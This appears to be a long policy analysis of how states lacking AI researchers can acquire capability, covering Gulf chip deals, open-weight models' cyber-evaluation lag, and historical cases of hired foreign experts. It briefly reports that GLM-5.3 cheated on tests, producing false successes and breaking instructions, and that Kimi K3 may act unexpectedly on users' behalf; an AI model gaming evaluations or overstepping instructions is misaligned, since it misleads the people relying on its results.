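In *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects to train models from scratch as of June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. All of the resulting models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government investment, but neither has gained a frontier model from it. These investment totals mix money spent with money promised.

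Models behind the frontier can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's own model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models. A government could presumably also use such a model on police files or intercepted messages, so being behind the frontier would limit its capacity for repression less than its capacity for AI research.

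Some rankings make the Gulf look stronger than this. Counterpoint Research calls the Middle East the world's most mature region for sovereign AI in the first half of 2026, with the UAE in the lead, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*. The index compares national programmes, so a country can lead it with models well behind those of American and Chinese companies. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) credits the UAE's rise to state coordination, long-term planning and capital, which are the inputs a state short of researchers is most likely to have.

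### Who controls the chips in the Gulf

A chip in Abu Dhabi may have an Emirati owner, an American operator and a foreign customer. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. Humain and xAI have announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Zalayat (2026) writes in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* that the Gulf states hope AI can replace oil and gas as a source of growth, stability and power, which helps explain why they accept foreign conditions on their projects.

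*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that Microsoft required the Emirati company G42 to end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms as a condition of its $1.5 billion investment in 2024. G42 then gained access to advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models. Saudi Arabia has kept Huawei in its telephone network and still obtained American chips, though with security and reporting requirements. The US government has evidently held the two countries to different standards.

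In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and Humain. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H200, 35,000 of them could complete the South Korean training run in about three days, provided the work divided perfectly among them. But G42 also rents compute to others, so the country's own researchers will not necessarily use the chips it is allowed to import.

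The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) greatly loosened the conditions for the UAE on 10 July 2026.

| Who receives advanced AI chips in the UAE | Terms since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | No licence needed. State-owned companies and contractors are not included |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply again unless they have become American companies |
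| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| Other companies | A licence, or approval to join the list |

Separate American restrictions on particular uses and users still apply, but the rule restricts military use much less than earlier export policy did. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that countries could use chips meant for civilian purposes to jump-start military programmes. The UAE's armed forces would not need to divert civilian chips, because they can now import chips directly.

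A government that imports chips still needs people to run them, and it gives up some secrecy if it leaves this to an American company. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that questions put to an AI system can reveal what a state is preparing for, and that American law can reach an American operator's records even when the servers are abroad. A state planning something the United States opposed would probably want its own staff in charge, so the shortage of engineers would still be a problem.

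The permissions may not last. Hancock reports that American lawmakers want to add several bills on chip controls to the annual defence act. G42's approval expires in April 2027 in any case.

The war with Iran probably made chips easier for the UAE to import, but it also made data centres a target. The Federal Register rule lists the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, among the reasons for treating the country better. Iran began retaliatory strikes on the Gulf in February 2026 and said it had targeted cloud-computing facilities because they supported military operations. The UAE intercepted thousands of missiles and drones, but some of Amazon's sites were hit. Investors largely stayed, and MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* reports that one week later the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

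The war may have done more harm to recruitment, because a rich state can rebuild a damaged data centre more easily than it can persuade foreign engineers to work within range of Iranian missiles. In April 2026 the Baker Institute (2026) still counted access to talent among the Gulf's advantages in AI, but the following month a G42 executive told Semafor that the conflict was deterring skilled workers from coming to the UAE.

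## Downloading open weights

A state that cannot assemble a team like K2 Horizon's can download a comparable model for free. It then skips the stage where inexperience should hurt most, though it still needs some skilled people.

### What the file replaces

A weights file is a finished product, unlike Klaus Fuchs's papers on the bomb. Software combines the user's text with the numbers in the file to produce an answer, and it works equally well whether or not the user understands those numbers. The user doesn't have to collect training text, test settings on small models, fix a failing training run or teach the model to follow instructions.

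Engineers still have to serve the model, which means loading it onto chips and handling many requests at once. They may also want to adapt it to the state's language or data. To do more than write text, the model needs a connection to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. This connection can go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of the 2.8-trillion-weight model, warns that the model's answers may become very unstable if the connecting software doesn't return its earlier reasoning with each new request. It also warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

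Finally, somebody has to check the output. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could carry out multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in other tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that some of its successes were not genuine. A ministry that uses the model because it has no experienced security engineer might have nobody who can spot the false ones.

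### Hardware for 2.8 trillion weights

The estimate of 35 H100s for Kimi K3 allowed one byte per weight, but Moonshot AI stores most of the weights at 4 bits, or half a byte. At 4 bits throughout, the file would take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The real file is about 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot AI kept some parts of the model at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model is too big for one server with eight H200s (1.13 terabytes) but fits on two (2.26 terabytes). Newer chips have more memory, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of free software for running models, reports that Kimi K3 can "barely fit" on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s.

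Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips with very fast connections between them. This advice is for running the model efficiently for many users, but one or two servers are enough to run it. At $3 an hour per chip, renting 16 H200s would cost about $420,000 a year, and renting 64 would cost about $1.7 million. The faster chips and connections that Moonshot AI has in mind would cost more, but still very little for a government.

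A user posting on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, got Kimi K3 working on two servers with eight H200 chips each. The first software package failed because it loaded 130 gigabytes onto each chip when about 98 should have been enough, and doubling the number of chips hardly helped. A second package worked after the user specified which network card each server should use and moved temporary files off a shared disk, where 16 processes were interfering with each other. The model then started in 13 minutes.

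These are ordinary problems for an engineer who runs clusters, and the user published the solutions for others to copy. The vLLM developers had already done much harder work, rewriting parts of their software for the model's unusual design and cutting one preparatory step from 870 microseconds to 34. A buyer gets this work free and can start the model on suitable chips with a single command, whereas A. Q. Khan's customers had no comparable help with their centrifuges.

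But the two-server installation was slow. It produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 a second for 54 requests at once. It could hold about 309,000 tokens at a time, less than a third of the model's maximum. On 16 newer chips, vLLM's developers reached 118 tokens a second for one user, and 370 when they added a small model that predicts the next few tokens for the large one to check.

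Speed matters more for some dangerous capabilities than for others. A small hacking team could manage with two servers. But a security service that wanted 500 tokens of analysis on each of a million intercepted messages a day would need about 40 installations, or some 630 chips, because one installation running at 147 tokens a second produces about 12.7 million tokens a day. Better engineers or a smaller model could reduce that number considerably. A rich state could also buy the extra chips, so inexperience is much less of a problem in running a model than in training one.

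### How far behind the best closed models?

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. The comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse-engineering programs and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suit somebody with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit somebody with one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

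The second test, called "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The institute ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and recorded how far it got without human help.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The institute therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

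DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for cyberattack even when it was new. The headline range therefore applies only to the best open model.

The open models also cost less to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so a state that runs the models on its own chips would pay a different amount.

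The institute cautions that the simulated company in the network test has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the attacker starts with access to the network. When a model gets stuck, it's unclear whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only cyberattack, so the lag could be quite different for biology or military planning.

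A state's actual lag also varies over time. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks when it was released. A state that relied on it then fell further behind with each better closed model, until the next good open model came out.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Later in July the British institute tested Kimi K3 together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

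The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the best closed models reached it in an average of 20 tasks.

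Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on its developer's own tests. Moonshot AI reports a score of 67.5 on one set of software engineering tasks, compared with 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot AI tuned the model to do well on public tests. He writes in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but perform less well on unfamiliar problems. Clark works for a competitor, but the ExploitBench result fits his suspicion. A government that chose a model by its published scores could find it weaker than expected in a particular capability.

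The joint assessment has two limits. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models. The institutes also turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get these models with safeguards on. For a state that wants to carry out an attack, the gap in usable ability between Kimi K3 and the closed models may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

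The next open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, did much better. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, and it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to KrASIA. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help. Its results came close to those of Mythos Preview, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability.

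In July the British institute had warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump. Within weeks, one open model nearly matched it on exploits. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model so far.

The estimates of the lag differ mainly because they measure different things. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and its 2026 report on DeepSeek V4-Pro cover general ability as well as cyberattack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines many cyber tests.

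| Open model | Released in 2026 | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | 5 months on short cyber tasks, more than 7 on the simulated network (UK AISI); about 8 overall (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 4 months on short cyber tasks, almost 7 on the network (UK AISI); about 6 overall (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 6 to 7 months on combined cyber tests (Barry); about 4 on building exploits, judging by Mythos Preview's date |

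For comparison, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag at four to eight months, using outside data on models released up to October 2025. Someone who downloaded a model in 2026 was therefore usually less than a year behind, without having trained anything. Probably few buyers of fighter aircraft or centrifuges have come so close to the leaders with so little experience.

### Adapting a foreign model

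K2 Think, the reasoning model that MBZUAI adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, has 32 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take 64 gigabytes, so the finished model fits on a single H200. Post-training needs more memory than inference because the software also has to track how to change the weights, but a model of this size is still far easier to work with than Kimi K3.

The UAE could therefore have a national model without paying for a large training run. It still needed people who could choose practice problems, grade the answers and notice when the model was getting worse. K2 Think is poor evidence of what a state without such people could do, because MBZUAI is a research university and the UAE had already trained models from scratch. The same is true of Jais 3, whose developers improved K2 Horizon's Arabic. The Swiss canton that adapted Apertus for translation had a narrower aim, and a small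 team can probably achieve most with a narrow aim. None of these cases provides a reliable estimate of the minimum number of staff needed.

Z.ai's work shows how much skilled post-training can add. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, KrASIA reports, but its ExploitBench score is more than twice as high. Two states that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could have ended up with very different capabilities if one had a team as good as Z.ai's. But the state without such a team had to wait only about two months for Z.ai to publish the improved version, so waiting can make up for a good deal of missing skill as long as developers keep publishing their models.

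A state needs its own specialists or hired ones to adapt a model to data that only it has, such as its police files or radar recordings. Waiting does not help, because no foreign developer will publish a model adapted to that data.

A state that downloads a finished model also inherits its developer's choices. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model, its answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. This bias was easy to find and would matter little to a Gulf government working in Arabic, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that ordinary tests may miss other differences in how Chinese models behave. A state with few researchers would struggle to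 find a hidden weakness in a model it had connected to its weapons or intelligence systems.

A developer cannot enforce its safeguards on a state that holds the model's weights. If the model is closed, the developer can monitor users, block dangerous requests and close accounts. It can do none of this once someone runs a copy on their own machines, and it cannot take the copy back.

### If developers stop publishing

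Downloading a model doesn't give a state the ability to make the next one. If developers stop publishing open models when the best one is six months behind the frontier, a state still using it a year later will be about 18 months behind. That lag would matter more for hacking than for a fixed task such as translating intercepted messages.

A few Chinese companies make nearly all the best open models, and they have several reasons to publish less, including safety. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Two weeks makes no difference to a foreign government, but a company that agrees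 to a short delay for safety may later agree to a longer one.

Money and politics may matter more. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Chinese developers are making heavy losses, that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China might change its policy if somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. They recommend open weights as a hedge against losing access to American models, but a state that relies only on Chinese releases still depends on a foreign supplier.

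Other developers might fill part of the gap. In July 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed an open letter in favour of open models, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Nvidia and MBZUAI already publish models. A state would lose all access to new open models only if all of these developers stopped releasing them, which seems unlikely, but it could easily lose access to the best ones.

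### Efforts to restrict Chinese open models

American officials have discussed restrictions on Chinese open models for more than a year, mainly to reduce American companies' dependence on them. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign organisations, and officials later weighed procurement rules and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By October 2026 the government had not listed any laboratory over claims that it had copied American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November it was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

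The committee's joint report calls for an American alternative, better records of which models companies use, and penalties for copying. It compares Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which was cheap and good enough to spread widely before Congress paid to remove it. Supporters of open models answer that these models let users keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and avoid dependence on a supplier that can change or withdraw it. The British institute accepts these benefits but calls the risk of misuse irreversible. Both sides have a point, because the benefits and the risk both come from the developer's lack of control over the model.

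Rules on what American companies may use would not stop a foreign government from downloading a model. Even the Entity List has little effect on publication. Z.ai was already on the list, under its former name Zhipu, when it released GLM-5.3. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

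Restricting the production of new models is probably more effective. Chinese developers need chips, and American officials and companies accuse them of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a wider clampdown by the US government and American AI companies in November. If these measures work, they will also slow the supply of open weights to every other state. They will not affect the models that states already have, and GLM-5.3 is capable enough to worry American officials.

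### Did the finished product work as predicted?

The evidence on capability supports the prediction that downloaded weights would disappoint buyers less than any purchase that still required a lot of trial and error. Anyone can download a model that was at most several months behind the frontier when it was released, and the hardware to run it costs less than one fighter aircraft. The user with two servers had problems that took skill to solve, but they involved running computers rather than doing AI research.

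The evidence on what states with few researchers can do with such a model is much weaker. Nearly all the cyber tests were run by security specialists, who knew how to set up the models and recognise a real success. No one has run a comparable test in which several governments with different numbers of experienced staff receive the same weights and chips. GLM-5.3's cheating suggests that an inexperienced team could fail by acting on a false result it did not recognise.

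A shortage of researchers therefore matters less for running a good model than for adapting one to the state's own secret data or replacing one that has fallen behind. A rich government would naturally try to hire foreigners for the last two tasks.

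## Hiring foreign experts

A government that cannot staff an AI project from its own population can hire foreigners in three ways. It can recruit individual specialists to work with its own people, bring in a team that has worked together before, or pay outsiders to do the work and hand over the result. Individual specialists need capable local colleagues, a team needs them less, and a government that contracts out the work may need hardly any until the contract ends.

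Experienced people can save a buyer a lot of trial and error. Many of Iran's early centrifuges flew apart because technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that unbalanced the rotors. Iran's engineers took some time to find the cause, but anyone who had worked in a centrifuge plant could have told them to wear gloves. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) uses this story to show the value of tacit knowledge, yet she found that successful nuclear states almost never hired foreigners for any significant part of the work. They used their own citizens and sent many of the first generation abroad to train. Five South African laboratory heads, for instance, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

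Carrigan also points out that a widely feared wave of hiring never happened. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American officials worried that its unemployed weapons scientists would go to work for states such as Libya and North Korea. Many Soviet scientists emigrated to the West instead.

The rule has big exceptions. The wartime American project relied heavily on European refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, and the Soviet Union used German specialists. Both countries already had many good physicists for the newcomers to work with. The rarity of hiring does not prove that it fails, because it is unclear how often other states tried to hire foreigners and found none willing to come. The results of the states that did hire are better evidence of whether hiring works.

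### A physicist with a blank cheque

In 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. He was relying on Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist with a laboratory on an island in Patagonia. Perón had given him a blank cheque and made him his personal representative in the area, according to Physics Today's *More on the Value of Ronald Richter’s Work*.

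Colonel González, who supervised the project, consulted the Argentine physicist Enrique Gaviola and then a group of professors and engineers, who were very sceptical of the research. According to Puglisi, González resigned after a bitter argument with Richter, and a former aide of Perón's replaced him in 1952.

Perón then appointed a committee of five, including the physicist José Balseiro. *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive* (Luzuriaga, 2005) explains that Balseiro needed only rough calculations to show that Richter's method could not work. The committee also tried to reproduce the results on the island and found that the temperature was far too low for fusion. It reported in September 1952, and the government soon ended the project. *End of a Project* (Physics Today, 1953) repeated an unconfirmed story that the authorities had dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter.

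The later Physics Today article puts the cost at $300 million or more in the money of the time. That figure is probably too high, since it would mean a million dollars for each worker, but Argentina got no fusion for whatever it spent. Perón could not judge Richter's work himself, and he had given Richter enough authority to ignore the Argentines who could. Argentina at least had such people, and in 1955 Balseiro founded a physics institute in nearby Bariloche. A state without its own physicists would have had to hire another foreigner to check Richter's work.

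Honest specialists may also achieve little on their own. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Libya told inspectors it never produced a working centrifuge, despite help from a European expert. At least two experts from the German company MAN brought blueprints and design knowledge to Iraq, which had its own team for them to advise. Iraq planned to have 500 centrifuges running together by 1996, but the Gulf War stopped the work before it was clear whether the plan was realistic.

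### Egypt's rocket team

Egypt hired a group of West German engineers from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart to build ballistic missiles. President Nasser had wanted the missiles since the Suez war of 1956, but the Soviet Union would not sell him any. NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview* recounts that Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke brought designs based on German and French rockets to Cairo in 1960 and took key management posts. Egypt had a rocket factory by the end of 1961 and carried out four test flights in July 1962, reportedly with success.

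This was fast progress for a country with hardly any rocket engineers. Egypt planned to build 900 missiles by 1970, but none entered service because the team never solved guidance. Its leaders' background in propulsion may help explain why the rockets flew but could not be aimed. A government with its own missile engineers might have noticed this gap in expertise before signing the contracts. The Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea* also blames widespread mismanagement.

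Egypt's missile programme depended on foreign experts who could leave. According to a review in Middle East Quarterly, the German experts were the programme's most vulnerable point as well as what the historian Owen Sirrs calls its "center of gravity". Israel's response ranged from assassinating scientists to making diplomatic protests in Bonn. Pilz, the last of the senior Germans, refused to renew his contract and left Cairo in secret, according to JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them*. About 40 foreign experts were still in Egypt, down from 65 a year earlier, according to a January 1966 press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Egypt tried to recruit younger experts, including some Americans, but cancelled the programme's funding in 1967.

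In early 1973 the Soviet Union finally delivered finished Scud missiles to Egypt, which fired three of them that October. Egypt had gained a usable weapon within months, after seven years of work with a hired team had produced none. But it could not use the missiles freely. It had to ask Moscow before firing them, and a Soviet diplomat involved in the transfer said that they stayed "practically under Soviet control".

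### The Germans in the Soviet bomb project

The Soviet Union got far more from its German specialists than Egypt did. Some of these specialists came from prison camps, and none could leave when they liked. The Soviet Union knew whom to look for because it sent physicists to find them. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, describes a search group that flew to Berlin in May 1945 and included the physicists Isaak Kikoin, Lev Artsimovich and Yuli Khariton. On the plane, their chief asked Kikoin which German institutes might matter, and the group drew up a list at once.

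The Germans then filled particular gaps. Nikolaus Riehl's group, with 14 German specialists, worked out how to make pure uranium metal at a plant near Moscow. By 1950 the plant had nearly 10,000 workers and no longer needed the Germans. Another group developed a wire-mesh filter for gaseous diffusion, an older method of enriching uranium. A document at the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified American records, ranks this filter second in importance to the uranium work.

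Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe led the centrifuge work, with a staff of more than 60. In March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with the message that the project would end unless the group could separate uranium by 1 April. They succeeded on 21 March. The deadline resembled those Hussein Kamel set in Iraq, but Steenbeck's group had been experimenting for more than a year and was already close.

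The work moved to a factory in Leningrad in 1952. Nikolai Sinyov, a Soviet engineer there, later called the German design impractical and said his own team had made all the remaining improvements. Zippe said he had worked on short centrifuges there with Soviet colleagues for two more years. Both men wanted credit for the invention, so neither is a neutral witness. But the Soviet Union could clearly carry on without the Germans, since it opened a prototype plant in 1957, after Zippe had gone home, and a full-scale one in the 1960s.

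Estimates of how much time the Germans saved the Soviet Union are rough. Nuclear Engineering International cites analysts who think German help brought the Soviet nuclear programme forward by perhaps five to ten years. Oleynikov thinks the Soviet Union would probably still have had a bomb without it within the ten years that American intelligence expected. It took four, so by that estimate the Germans saved at most about six years. Much of that saving came from captured material rather than from people. The Soviet Union took enough uranium from Germany to fuel its first experimental reactor and its first plutonium reactor.

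The Soviet Union tried to keep its centrifuge design secret but failed once the Germans went home. According to a CIA history, the authorities took the Germans at one site off all classified work in autumn 1952 and kept them for about two and a half years before sending the first group back. Zippe still remembered the centrifuge well enough to rebuild it in America.

### Students who did not come home

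A state can avoid relying on foreigners by sending its own people to train abroad, as Carrigan's successful states did, but some trainees may not return. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that this happened to Yugoslavia. The country received foreign aid that included three research reactors, scholarships and training in how to extract plutonium, but it lost some of its best scientists and never built a bomb.

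According to Hymans, foreign contacts make it easier for scientists to leave their country. A laboratory that has hosted a young physicist for two years can judge whether to offer him a job, and he knows what he would give up by going home. Scientists with a foreign reputation are also less willing to spend years on secret weapons work that they cannot publish. Some use their contacts to resist, as Ivan Supek did when he ran the institute in Zagreb. He campaigned against the regime's nuclear plans for years and relied on his international fame to make it hard for the secret police chief to remove him.

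Yugoslavia sent 440 scientists abroad for training in the 1950s. Most came back, but many of the most talented stayed abroad. Of the seven men who had led the three main institutes in the nuclear programme's first decade, six had resigned by 1961 and four had left the country. The seventh left in 1964. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the acting director of the Zagreb institute thought the order was a bluff, and within a month he had left for a research post in Washington.

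Fuhrmann was not convinced. In the roundtable that McAllister and colleagues published, he said Hymans would have to show that aid caused delay in most of the ten states with weak institutions that had tried to build a bomb. He could hardly think of a second case like Yugoslavia. India clearly benefited from civil nuclear help, and he thought Iraq, Libya and Syria would probably have done better if more of their people had trained abroad.

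Hymans replied that Fuhrmann was attacking a straw man. His claim was that badly run programmes gain much less from foreign help than well-run ones, and that some may end up worse off. This is easier to defend, but one detailed case can show only that such harm is possible. Even in Yugoslavia, Hymans considers bad management the main cause of failure. The largest wave of scientists left after the government had halved the nuclear budget in 1966 and opened the borders, and they might have left even without foreign contacts. His evidence from the 1950s is stronger, because the government tightly controlled emigration then and a foreign scholarship was one of the few ways to leave.

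Working conditions at home also mattered. Jovan Jovanovich, a physicist who left in 1955, wanted to return but noticed that people who had learned a lot abroad were not getting leading jobs. A government that wanted its students back from American AI laboratories would have to offer them interesting work as well as a good salary.

### Hired hackers and rented spyware

There are few examples of a state buying an entire nuclear programme as a service, but governments have bought hacking this way. The UAE hired former American intelligence staff for Project Raven, an operation that broke into Facebook and Google accounts and thousands of iPhones, according to MalaysiaNow (2022). Its targets included activists who, human rights groups say, were later arrested and tortured.

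Former members of the operation told Reuters in 2019 that the Americans found weaknesses, wrote or bought the tools and helped to monitor the targets, while an Emirati usually launched the attack. The UAE therefore had a capability that its own people could not yet have built. But when it moved the contract from an American company to an Emirati one in 2016, some of the Americans refused to transfer and went home. Apple's software updates had also made the operation's best tool for breaking into iPhones much less effective by the end of 2017. A state that hires hackers has to keep hiring them, or keep buying new tools, as defences improve.

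Commercial spyware requires even less skill from the buyer. Vendors such as the Israeli company NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, find flaws in phones, write the software and replace methods that stop working. The customer needs intelligence officers to choose targets and read the data collected from their phones, but hardly any hackers.

The customer also learns little about how to do the vendor's work, and the vendor can withdraw the product. In 2015, after intruders published its internal files, the Italian spyware company Hacking Team asked its customers to stop using its software. NSO ended its contract with the UAE after someone used its Pegasus spyware against the estranged wife of Dubai's ruler and her lawyers. The UAE had the money to look for another supplier, and there were several on the market, but it could not keep using Pegasus without NSO.

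Spyware is good evidence that a finished product, maintained by its supplier, can give a state a dangerous capability it could not have developed itself. Downloaded AI weights require more work from the state than spyware does, but no vendor can withdraw them.

### What the law forbids

Project Raven led the United States to restrict what former intelligence staff may do abroad. Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* has barred people who held certain intelligence posts from security-related work for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave. For China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, the ban is permanent. The head of their former agency can waive either ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Government Employment by Armed Services Retirees* notes that violators can be prosecuted and lose their security clearance.

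The ban covers foreign governments and the companies they control or finance. A critic writing in Lawfare thinks it goes too far, since it could stop a former officer from advising a foreign state's investment fund on an American security review. But the ban would still allow a repeat of Project Raven with staff who had been retired for three years. Older American hacking and export-control laws also apply, and in 2021 three former Raven operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges under them.

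The ban does not cover AI researchers who have only worked for private companies. Export-control rules could restrict them from helping foreign militaries, and a former employer could sue them for taking trade secrets, but they may otherwise be free to accept a job in the Gulf. A hostile state would have more trouble hiring them, partly because of sanctions and partly because few good researchers would want to move there.

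### Who came to Abu Dhabi

The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute announced its first Falcon model in March 2023 and said the model advanced the country's "sovereign capabilities in AI" (Technology Innovation Institute (2023)). Foreigners did much of the important work. Julien Launay, a French engineer formerly at the Paris company LightOn, joined the institute in 2022 and led the development of Falcon-180B, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Julien Launay*. Training that model's 180 billion weights on 3.5 trillion tokens of text took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as K2 Horizon took three years later.

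The results were good for the time. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* ranks a smaller model in the family fourth of the ten Epoch was tracking when the model was released in May 2023. Launay's biography places Falcon-180B just behind OpenAI's GPT-4, though a biography is likely to be flattering. The UAE had found people who could train a competitive model and had given them enough compute to do it within about a year.

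Launay left in 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that he went to Hugging Face and then founded Adaptive, a Paris company, with Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, who had also worked on Falcon. Launay and Hesslow had known each other since their time at the Paris start-up, so the institute had hired people who were used to working together and then lost them as a group.

The programme continued after they left. The institute still had the weights and later released Falcon-H1, whose largest version is far smaller than Falcon-180B. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because developers everywhere were learning to get more out of smaller models. But a model does not stay competitive for long without people who can build its successor. Falcon-40B now ranks 229th of 248 on Epoch AI's list.

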